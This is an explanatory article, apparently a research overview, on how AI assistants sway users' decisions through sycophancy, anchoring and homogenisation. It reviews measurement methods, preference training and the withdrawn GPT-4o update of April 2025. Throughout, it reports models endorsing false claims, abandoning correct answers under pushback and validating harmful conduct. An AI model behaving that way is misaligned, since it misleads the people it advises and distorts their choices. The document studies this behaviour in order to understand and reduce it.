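# How AI assistants shape user decisions through sycophancy, anchoring and homogenisation

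## How a suggestion enters a decision, and how its influence is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text how to reply to almost any request. People use them for advice, drafting and looking things up. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) put ChatGPT's users at 900 million a week in February 2026, and say people ask such assistants about money, job searches, medical guidance and legal matters, among other things.

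An assistant's answer can change a user's decision in several ways. The model may agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the evidence warrants, which researchers call sycophancy. Its number, draft or idea may pull the user's own judgement towards it, which is anchoring. At the extreme, the user adopts the answer with little or no checking, which is deference. When many people consult similar models, their work or choices may also become more alike, which is homogenisation. Because sycophancy starts from the user's view and anchoring from the model's, the two can push in opposite directions within a single conversation. To separate them, researchers need a record of what the user thought beforehand.

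### One consultation, step by step

Suppose a manager has to estimate how many days it will take to move a shop's website to a new payment system, and already has a figure in mind, perhaps 60 days. This is the initial leaning, the choice or estimate that a person favours before consulting the model. It need not be firm. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants each work through ten of 30 decision tasks. They asked only which of two directions a person leaned in, and paid nothing for the answer. The stated leaning still predicted what people chose when they never talked to an AI.

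The wording of a question often reveals which answer the user leans towards. "Is 60 days enough?" reveals more than "How long does this usually take?" *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) looked for such leading questions in about 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots. Of the messages that asked about treatments, about 23% named a treatment and asked whether it would work, instead of asking which treatment was best. Two clinicians read 75 of these messages. Both judged the treatment inappropriate in 18 cases, and neither did in 39. A leading question can therefore be sensible, but it still gives the model a suggestion to agree with.

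People tend to word queries to fit what they already believe, mostly without meaning to. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), people named a food whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search query about it. The slant of the query followed the writer's prior belief (a correlation of 0.34), yet only 8% said they had wanted to confirm what they believed. In another of the paper's experiments, people who read ChatGPT 3.5's answers to oppositely worded queries came away with different beliefs. This can happen without sycophancy, because an accurate answer to a question about the risks of caffeine will mostly be about risks.

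Sycophancy acts at the next step, in the content and tone of the reply. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes it as a tendency to match the user's stated or implied beliefs, often at the expense of truth. Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because the manager's figure of 60 days may be right, and a manager who knows the website has supplied evidence along with an opinion. *BASIL* (2025), a method for assessing sycophancy, accounts for this by presenting the question in an abstract form, with a third party's belief, or with the user's own. If the model's estimate shifts further for the user's belief than for the same belief attributed to a third party, the extra shift is hard to attribute to evidence.

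The manager then reads the reply, which gives a figure of, say, 70 days. Anchoring acts at this point, and psychologists have found that even an irrelevant number can somewhat influence people's estimates. The manager can keep their first figure, adjust it or replace it. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) sets out these options for advice between humans. A manager who adopts the 70 days after checking it against last year's projects has replaced the first figure without deferring. Deferring means replacing it without checking, which research on automated systems calls by an older name, automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, distinguishes errors of commission, where people adopt a wrong output uncritically, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

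Homogenisation is invisible in any one of these conversations. It shows only when somebody lines up the results of many.

### Advice weight

Yaniv's experiments use what has become the standard measure of how far advice moves a person. In one of them, thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. Later they saw each question again, with their own estimate and another student's beside it, and gave a final answer. The advice weight is the share of the distance to the suggestion that they moved:

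w = (final − initial) / (suggestion − initial)

In Yaniv's sample question, a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser says 1830. If the student then settled on 1885, they would have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the adviser's guess, giving the advice a weight of about 0.27, the average in that experiment. The canal opened in 1869, so the adviser's guess was slightly worse than the student's. Moving partway toward it would still have helped, because one guess was too late and the other too early.

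A weight of 0 means the person ignored the suggestion, 1 means they adopted it fully, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. The person's first estimate is essential because someone who finishes close to the model's answer may have followed it or may have started there. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) gives this problem as a reason for using advice weight.

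*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio is unreliable when the user's initial estimate is close to the advice. A manager who starts at 69 days, reads 70 and settles on 72 has a weight of 3. If the manager starts at 70, the weight is undefined because the denominator is zero. Researchers often clip stray values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues caution that this can mask the true size of the anchoring effect. The zero denominator is a more serious problem for studying sycophancy, because the formula can't measure the influence of a model that repeats the user's own estimate, even if the user becomes much more confident in it.

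Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found that they moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Many researchers treat 50% as the rational benchmark, because the average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than one alone. This benchmark transfers poorly to AI, because a user who has much less knowledge than the model should probably move further, and a user who has just told the model what answer they expect can't count the reply as independent. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* instead interprets the weight as w = r/(1 + r), where r is how precise the person takes the advice to be relative to their own estimate. Moving halfway then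 means treating the two as equally precise, while a weight of 0.75 means treating the advice as three times as precise.

An average weight also doesn't show how individuals responded. A mean of 0.5 could describe a group in which everyone went halfway, or one in which half the people copied the suggestion and the rest ignored it. Of the 450 answers in Yaniv's experiment, 58% had weights of about 0.3 or less and 22% had weights of about 0.7 or more, with relatively few in between. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues therefore use over 100,000 observations from 49 studies to model the decision in two stages. People first choose whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and those who compromise then choose how far to move.

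### Polarisation and similarity

When a decision has no right answer, or when people can state a direction but no number, Conlon and Schwardmann compare groups. They define polarisation as the gap in average choices between people who leaned one way beforehand and people who leaned the other. In one of their tasks, participants decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Suppose, with invented figures, that without AI the people inclined to send a lot send $2.00 on average and the others send $0.60. If a chat changes those averages to $1.80 and $0.80, the gap falls from $1.40 to $1.00 and the chat has depolarised the choices. If the gap widens instead, the chat has polarised them. To put all 30 tasks on one scale, they divide by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of choices in the group without AI. A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because both sides may have moved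 towards the same mistake.

Essays and stories have no distance in days or dollars. For these, researchers turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a trained model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The usual score for a collection of n texts is the average over all pairs:

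H = [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σ xᵢ·xⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

Each x is an embedding scaled to length one, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. A higher H means less diversity. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) computes H within one model, from 50 answers to the same prompt, and between two models, by pairing every answer from one with every answer from the other. It also measures the share of four-character sequences that two texts have in common, which is a cruder check but needs no embeddings.

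Cosine similarity between text embeddings is easy to misread as a measure of homogenisation because it also depends on the embedding model and the length of the texts. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found that the average similarity between random pairs of Reddit comments was 0.11 under one embedding model and 0.92 under another. They also cut 20,000 comments to their first 10 words and, separately, to their first 150. Under the second model, average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones, although the authors and topics were the same. An assistant that only made everyone's writing longer could therefore appear to homogenise it. Liu and Shu address this by comparing texts within bands of similar length.

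A high similarity score also needs a baseline. Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which score around 0.11, and treated scores above 0.8 as convergence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this work and found that answers to the same prompt had a median score of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the 2025 paper passed that mark two to three times as often, so some effect remained. But Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, so their data can't show how similar people's answers to the same prompts would have been.

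### Five estimates and one suggestion

An invented example shows how individual and group results can differ. Five people estimate the length of a project at 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 days. They all then see the model's estimate of 70. Each person moves halfway towards it (w = 0.5), so their estimates become 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95, and the spread halves.

If the project takes 80 days, the average individual error falls from 24 days to 13. Four of the five people are closer to the truth than before, although the group's average has moved from exactly right to 75 days. If the project takes 110 days, the average individual error rises only from 34 days to 35, but the error of the group's average rises from 30 to 35. Averaging the estimates used to reduce the error by four days, but it no longer helps because all five people now underestimate.

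Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, gives the standard explanation that pooling works because people's errors are partly independent, so averaging cancels them while keeping the information people share. A suggestion that everyone sees adds a shared error, which averaging can't remove. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) calls AI help with forecasting a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source, so the five estimators might never learn that they had asked the same adviser.

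So far the model has given everyone the same number. Now let it lean towards each user. If x is the user's estimate, m the group's average and s the strength of the leaning, then

suggestion = m + s(x − m)

At s = 0 everyone hears the group's average. At s = 1 each user hears their own estimate back, and above 1 the model exaggerates it. A user who moves a share w of the way ends at (1 − w)x + w[m + s(x − m)]. Subtracting m and collecting terms gives

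final − m = (1 − w + ws)(x − m)

Everyone's distance from the average, and with it the spread of the whole group, changes by the factor 1 − w + ws. For the same five people, again moving halfway:

| s | Suggestions (days) | Final estimates (days) | Final spread ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 50, 65, 80, 95, 110 | 0.75 |
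| 1 | 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 20, 50, 80, 110, 140 | 30, 55, 80, 105, 130 | 1.25 |

Advice narrows the differences between users when s is below 1, leaves them unchanged at 1 and widens them above 1. The gap between people with opposite leanings changes by the same factor as the spread. The more a model bends towards each user, the less alike it makes them, so sycophancy works against homogenisation. However, a plainly sycophantic model, with s at 0.5, can still bring people closer together.

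Real users will depart from the formula. It holds w constant, but the more knowledgeable students in another of Yaniv's experiments gave a weight of 0.33 to advice near their own estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it. A sycophantic suggestion is close to the user's estimate, so it may carry more weight. A model that leans towards its users also does not protect them from a shared error. If its suggestions centre on 70 instead of the group's average of 80, the group's average still drops by five days, whatever the value of s.

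### The comparison group

Suppose that researchers score decision quality against a standard fixed in advance, and that users of an agreeable AI average 60 points while users of a critical one average 70. Agreeableness lowered the average by ten points relative to the critical version, but whether the agreeable AI did any harm depends on how people score without AI. If they average 50, both versions helped. If they average 65, the agreeable version hurt and the critical one helped. If they average 80, both versions hurt.

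Comparing an agreeable AI with a critical one helps a developer choose between the two styles, but a person deciding whether to consult an assistant at all needs a comparison with a control group that uses no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann note that a 2025 experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, on people's willingness to repair a personal conflict, compared a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one, so it could not show the effect of talking to an AI compared with deciding alone.

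Their own design allows both comparisons. Each participant made some decisions without a chat, some after talking to a chatbot that behaved like an ordinary consumer product, and some after talking to a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The default opening message, which participants could edit, stated that leaning. Chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, while participants in the no-chat control condition went straight to their decision, so Conlon and Schwardmann had to check separately whether the extra time to think could explain their results.

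## Why models agree with their users, and how often

Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then train it further to answer requests. Much of this later work is preference training, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer, or that another model predicts they would prefer. People may prefer an answer because it is accurate, because it is clear or because it takes their side, and a rating doesn't record the reason.

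### How ratings become agreement

In the usual training procedure, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to score answers by how likely raters are to pick them. The developer then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often. If raters even slightly favour answers that match their views, the scores will reflect that preference, and training the assistant on them can strengthen it.

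By 2021 researchers had suggested that training on human judgement might produce answers that please people but are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in human ratings of 15,000 pairs of answers, from a dataset that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had collected. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

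The same researchers examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As they optimised answers more strongly for its scores, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a second version of the reward model by adding a dialogue to its input in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. When they used this version to pick the best of many candidate answers, the results were more truthful than with the original, so the original had sometimes scored agreeable answers above truthful ones.

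Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when optimisation makes the problem worse. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard form of preference training.) A common type of reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

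Optimisation then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where β is the strength of the optimisation, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time when the user is wrong. The formula gives a score gap of 0.2. Suppose also that the untrained model agrees with the mistaken user 20% of the time, and that all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers another. Training at β = 1 raises the rate of agreement only to 23%. The rate reaches 40% at β = 5 and 65% at β = 10, so a slight preference among raters can lead the model to agree with mistaken users most of the time.

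Real answers vary in score, so the general result is

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the original rate of agreement, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. If the model almost never agreed with a particular falsehood, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little agreement to amplify. As β grows, the averages give more weight to extreme scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps in favour of agreement were common.

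The theory depends on raters favouring agreement even when it is unwarranted, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three preference datasets by how far they sided with the user. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often tied on agreeableness. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

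The averages hide a large difference on moral and interpersonal claims that the graders judged invalid. On these claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Raters in general don't seem to want flattery, but some ways of collecting ratings reward it, and optimisation could considerably amplify a 23-point margin.

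Developers also use AI judges in place of human raters, and a judge's written instructions can have the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, using a judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that a judge's instructions can make a model more sycophantic, but not how much of the sycophancy in commercial assistants comes from them.

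### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the withdrawn model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

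OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

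The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the user data. It later called this the wrong decision and began adding tests for sycophancy.

The episode fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, in which giving more weight to a reward that partly tracks approval increases agreement. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that, according to former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin, developers deliberately trained models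 to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

### Forms of agreement

Researchers use the word sycophancy for several behaviours that need different tests. The manager planning the switch to a new payment system could meet any of them:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Endorsing a false claim | The manager says the old system closes in June. It closes in April, but the model plans for June. |
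| Dropping a correct answer under pushback | The model says April, the manager doubts it, and the model apologises and switches to June. |
| Endorsing the user's conduct | The manager has hidden a delay from a client, and the model calls this reasonable. |
| Accepting the user's framing | The manager asks how to make the developers work faster. The model offers tips without asking whether the deadline is realistic. |
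| Choosing supportive arguments | The manager leans towards 60 days. The model gives three reasons why that is enough and one why it may not be. |

Sharma and colleagues tested five models from 2023 or earlier: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. To see whether the models would endorse false claims, they added hesitant opinions to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, and it affected Llama 2 most and GPT-4 least. They also challenged the models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Reconsidering is sensible, because a user's doubt is some evidence of a mistake, but models changed correct answers even after stating high confidence in them.

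In another test, the researchers asked models to analyse famous poems but named the wrong poet, having checked that each model could identify the right one. The models often repeated the error without correcting it. They also praised the same argument, poem or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

These forms don't always occur together. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's claim but still validates the user. The researchers use the term social sycophancy for affirming a person's actions, perspectives or self-image in this way. Choosing supportive arguments is even harder to detect, because every argument the model gives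 may be true.

### How often models endorse what users do

In a paper published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000, the verdict was that the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature.

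The paper's headline is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The underlying rates show that this is a gap in percentage points, though it reads like a relative increase. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list model rates from 77% for Mistral-7B to 94% for DeepSeek-V3. These average about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at about 58%, far below even the lowest of their rates.

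| Prompts | Human endorsement | Average of 11 models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% | 77–94% |
| Reddit posts whose authors were judged wrong | 0%, by selection | 51% | 18–79% |
| Statements of harmful actions | No comparison | 47% | 22–71% |

The endorsement rates for advice and harmful actions leave out most of the replies. GPT-4o sorted each reply into explicit endorsement, explicit non-endorsement, implicit endorsement or neutral, and the rates count only the two explicit categories because people could label those more reliably. Two human annotators agreed on 49% of replies when they used all four categories, but on 84% when they only had to separate the explicit ones. For the advice questions, this rule excluded 57% to 86% of AI replies, depending on the model, and 69% of human replies.

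When every reply is counted, endorsement rates are lower and not all models exceed the human rate. GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user's action in 39% of all its replies to the advice questions, against 12% for people, while Mistral-7B and Qwen 2.5 endorsed it about as often as people or less. Excluding replies without an explicit stance affects the rates for harmful actions even more. GPT-5's reported rate of 57% is based on the 8% of its replies that took an explicit stance, and it explicitly endorsed the action in only about 4% of all its replies. When Cheng and colleagues also counted implicit endorsement, all the models exceeded the human rate on advice, but this result relies on the distinction that their annotators found difficult.

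A model's rank also depends on the type of prompt, which a single sycophancy score would hide. Qwen had the highest rate on the Reddit posts, at 79%, and the lowest on harmful actions, at 22%. Gemini 1.5 Flash sided with only 18% of the Reddit posters but endorsed 80% of the advice-seekers.

The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025. They used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the update that OpenAI withdrew can't explain the model's high rates.

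### Supportive arguments, and the trend over time

In a March 2026 experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann measured which arguments chatbots built on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 raised with users. They listed 201 considerations across their 30 decision tasks and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, mark which ones the chatbot raised. Ratings by human assistants correlated strongly with the model's. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the user's leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised in a conversation supported that leaning.

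Users might draw out supportive arguments themselves as a conversation goes on, so Conlon and Schwardmann also looked at the chatbot's first reply to the unedited opening message. The gap was still 23 points, so most of the tilt was present from the start.

They then sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more considerations supporting the leaning than opposing it, and about 65% were less sycophantic than the chatbot in the experiment. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but from 2024 onwards the upward trend was small and statistically insignificant (p = 0.136). This form of sycophancy may have stayed the same or increased slowly over that period, but there is no sign that developers had reduced it. The paper dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover models released in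 the second half of the year.

More recent tests examine whether models agree more when they have information about the user. In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues published results for 14 models on 3,298 messages they had written to provoke unwarranted agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Earlier conversation containing personal details also raised it, even when the details were somebody else's, while a long stretch of impersonal text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had written in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The new result suggests that the effect may be broad, at least on messages designed to trigger sycophancy. Assistants that store information about their users could therefore be more agreeable in daily use than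 tests with a blank history indicate.

### When no answer is correct

When a model accepts a user's false date, anyone can check the mistake. Questions such as whether to forgive a brother or spend one's savings on a long trip have no checkable answer, so researchers need another way to decide how much agreement is too much.

Cheng and colleagues compare models with people, which they describe as a measure of prevalence, not a standard for how models ought to behave. The human answers to all but 39 of the 3,027 advice questions were highly rated Reddit replies, and the rest came from professional columnists. Reddit users vote for replies that are blunt or entertaining as well as wise, and a friend or counsellor might endorse the user more often than the 39% found in the human answers. Part of the 48-point gap between models and people could therefore reflect how people reply on an online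 forum.

The verdicts on r/AmITheAsshole have some advantages as a yardstick. The posters asked for judgement, the commenters had the same one-sided story as the model, and Cheng and colleagues obtained similar results with paid crowdworkers as judges. The researchers acknowledge that the forum may reflect the norms of a particular population. Another problem is that they used only posters whom the forum had blamed, so a model could err only by being too lenient. The models had to choose between two verdicts, and choosing at random would have endorsed 50% of posters, almost exactly the models' average of 51%. We would also need to know how often the same models blame posters whom the forum cleared to distinguish leniency from poor judgement. The average rose to 56% when the models could reply freely, which is modest evidence of leniency.

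Conlon and Schwardmann's method needs no human verdict. They present models with the same decision from users who lean opposite ways, and check whether the arguments change. If a model mainly tells one user why to share money with a stranger and another why to keep it, the facts of the decision can't explain the difference. The users' values might explain some of it, because someone who leans towards sharing has revealed something about what they care about, and good advice on a personal choice should take that into account. The method is most convincing for tasks with a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, where a user's leaning has little bearing on which considerations are relevant.

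The Meta study instead classifies each claim before assessing the reply, with separate labels for claims that evidence refutes, claims that experts dispute, claims based on values or faith, and personal experiences that nobody else can verify. A reply counts as sycophantic only if it fails to challenge a claim that warrants it. The automated grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. This definition is closest to the ordinary meaning of sycophancy, but somebody still has to decide which claims warrant a challenge, and agreement among colleagues doesn't show that users or outside experts would choose the same ones.

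Some users want affirmation and know they are getting it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support, and they argue against eliminating such replies altogether. But one user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT provided illness statistics without question and kept the anxiety going. A reply can acknowledge someone's fear without endorsing or feeding it, and a test that records only whether the model agreed would miss this difference.

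## What agreement does to the user's decision

In 2026 two teams used large samples to test whether agreeable replies change what users believe or do, and their conclusions look incompatible. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies made people more certain that they were in the right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the chatbot was measurably sycophantic.

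### Personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, and preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. In the first two, each participant read one of four dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined being the poster. The forum's users had blamed the poster, which participants didn't know, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Some participants then read an AI reply that endorsed the poster's actions, and others read one that agreed with the forum's users. Participants in both groups wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

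In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their past with a live chatbot over eight turns. The researchers asked for conflicts similar to one of four examples, chosen to be ambiguous and fairly low in stakes. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, while the other disapproved of users' actions.

The table gives the average rating after the agreeable version minus the average after the disapproving one, with the percentage difference in brackets.

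| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. The difference in how right participants felt was about half as large as in the first experiment, and the difference in willingness to repair was about a third as large. People know far more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read, so a chatbot may be less able to change their minds. In their written messages, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

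Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling participants that a person had written the reply made a difference to either judgement. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but agreement swayed them just as much when they believed it came from an AI. It swayed them more if they saw the adviser as objective, and many described the agreeable model as objective or fair even though it was echoing their own view. Participants also trusted the agreeable model more, rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 13% higher.

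The experiments had no neutral model and no group without AI, so they can't show whether the agreeable model or the disapproving one changed people's minds. Judging from the published differences, people in the live chats rated their feeling of being in the right at about 4.2 on average after talking to the disapproving model and 5.2 after the agreeable one. If people who had talked to nobody would also have averaged 5.2, the agreeable model had no effect and the disapproving one made people doubt themselves, whereas a baseline of 4.2 would mean that the agreeable model accounts for the whole difference.

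It is also unclear who was right. In the imagined dilemmas, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think the agreeable reply misled people. In the live chats, nobody had heard the other side, so some participants who felt justified afterwards may have been right.

*Science* published the paper with a commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), in which the psychologist Anat Perry accepted that sycophantic AI distorts social judgements. In July it printed a more sceptical letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng agreed that the experiments established a causal effect but questioned the paper's comparison with human advice, since people flatter one another too. Meng added that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic and less usable (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026).

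In their response, Cheng and colleagues conceded that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect an assistant to be neutral. They wrote that it is an open question whether close friends would agree more or less often than such judges. Meng's doubt about the baseline mainly affects the claim that models agree more than people do, and doesn't undermine the three experiments, which compared one AI with another.

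### Thirty decisions with a no-AI control

Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 tasks from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not pick decisions that suited a particular result. Participants chose how much to invest in a fund, estimated a tax bill, or decided how many dull counting jobs to accept at 25 cents each. In 24 of the tasks the decision affected what somebody was paid. Participants decided alone, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with a more sycophantic one.

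Without AI, people with opposite leanings made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth. Both sides moved towards each other by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only 10 of those changes were statistically significant, even at a lenient threshold (p < 0.10). It widened significantly at that threshold in one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The researchers found no reliable difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

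A sycophantic chatbot can still discourage a user from the choice they favour. In one conversation, a participant leaned towards committing to more counting jobs. The chatbot replied that this could raise the participant's earnings, but then warned that repetitive work often feels longer than people expect.

In the seven tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of the no-AI control group, and were more certain of their decisions. Certainty rose by nearly as much in the subjective tasks, where there was no correct answer to show whether the decisions were better.

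The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of the narrowing. About 77% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary chatbot. The gap between users with opposite leanings was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without AI, a difference that could easily be chance, so the added sycophancy did not polarise choices relative to deciding alone. But people became more certain than they did with the ordinary chatbot. Their accuracy also seemed to improve less, although this difference was not significant in every analysis.

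Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the outcome. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to polarise choices. Only six correctly predicted that the chatbot would depolarise choices and that sycophancy would weaken this effect.

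Some of the narrowing is probably an artefact of three tasks that offered only two options. Anyone who changes their mind at random on these tasks can only switch to the other option, so extra noise brings the groups together. When the researchers rescored the tasks by how sure people were of each option, the average narrowing fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. The improvement in accuracy is evidence that noise doesn't explain the rest.

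Extra thinking time is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence against it is indirect. The gap did not narrow more on tasks with longer deliberation, but the content of the chatbot's replies did predict how far it narrowed. The conversations also differed from much everyday use, because the chatbot kept most replies to about two sentences and participants could earn a bonus for being engaged and on topic.

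### Political attitudes

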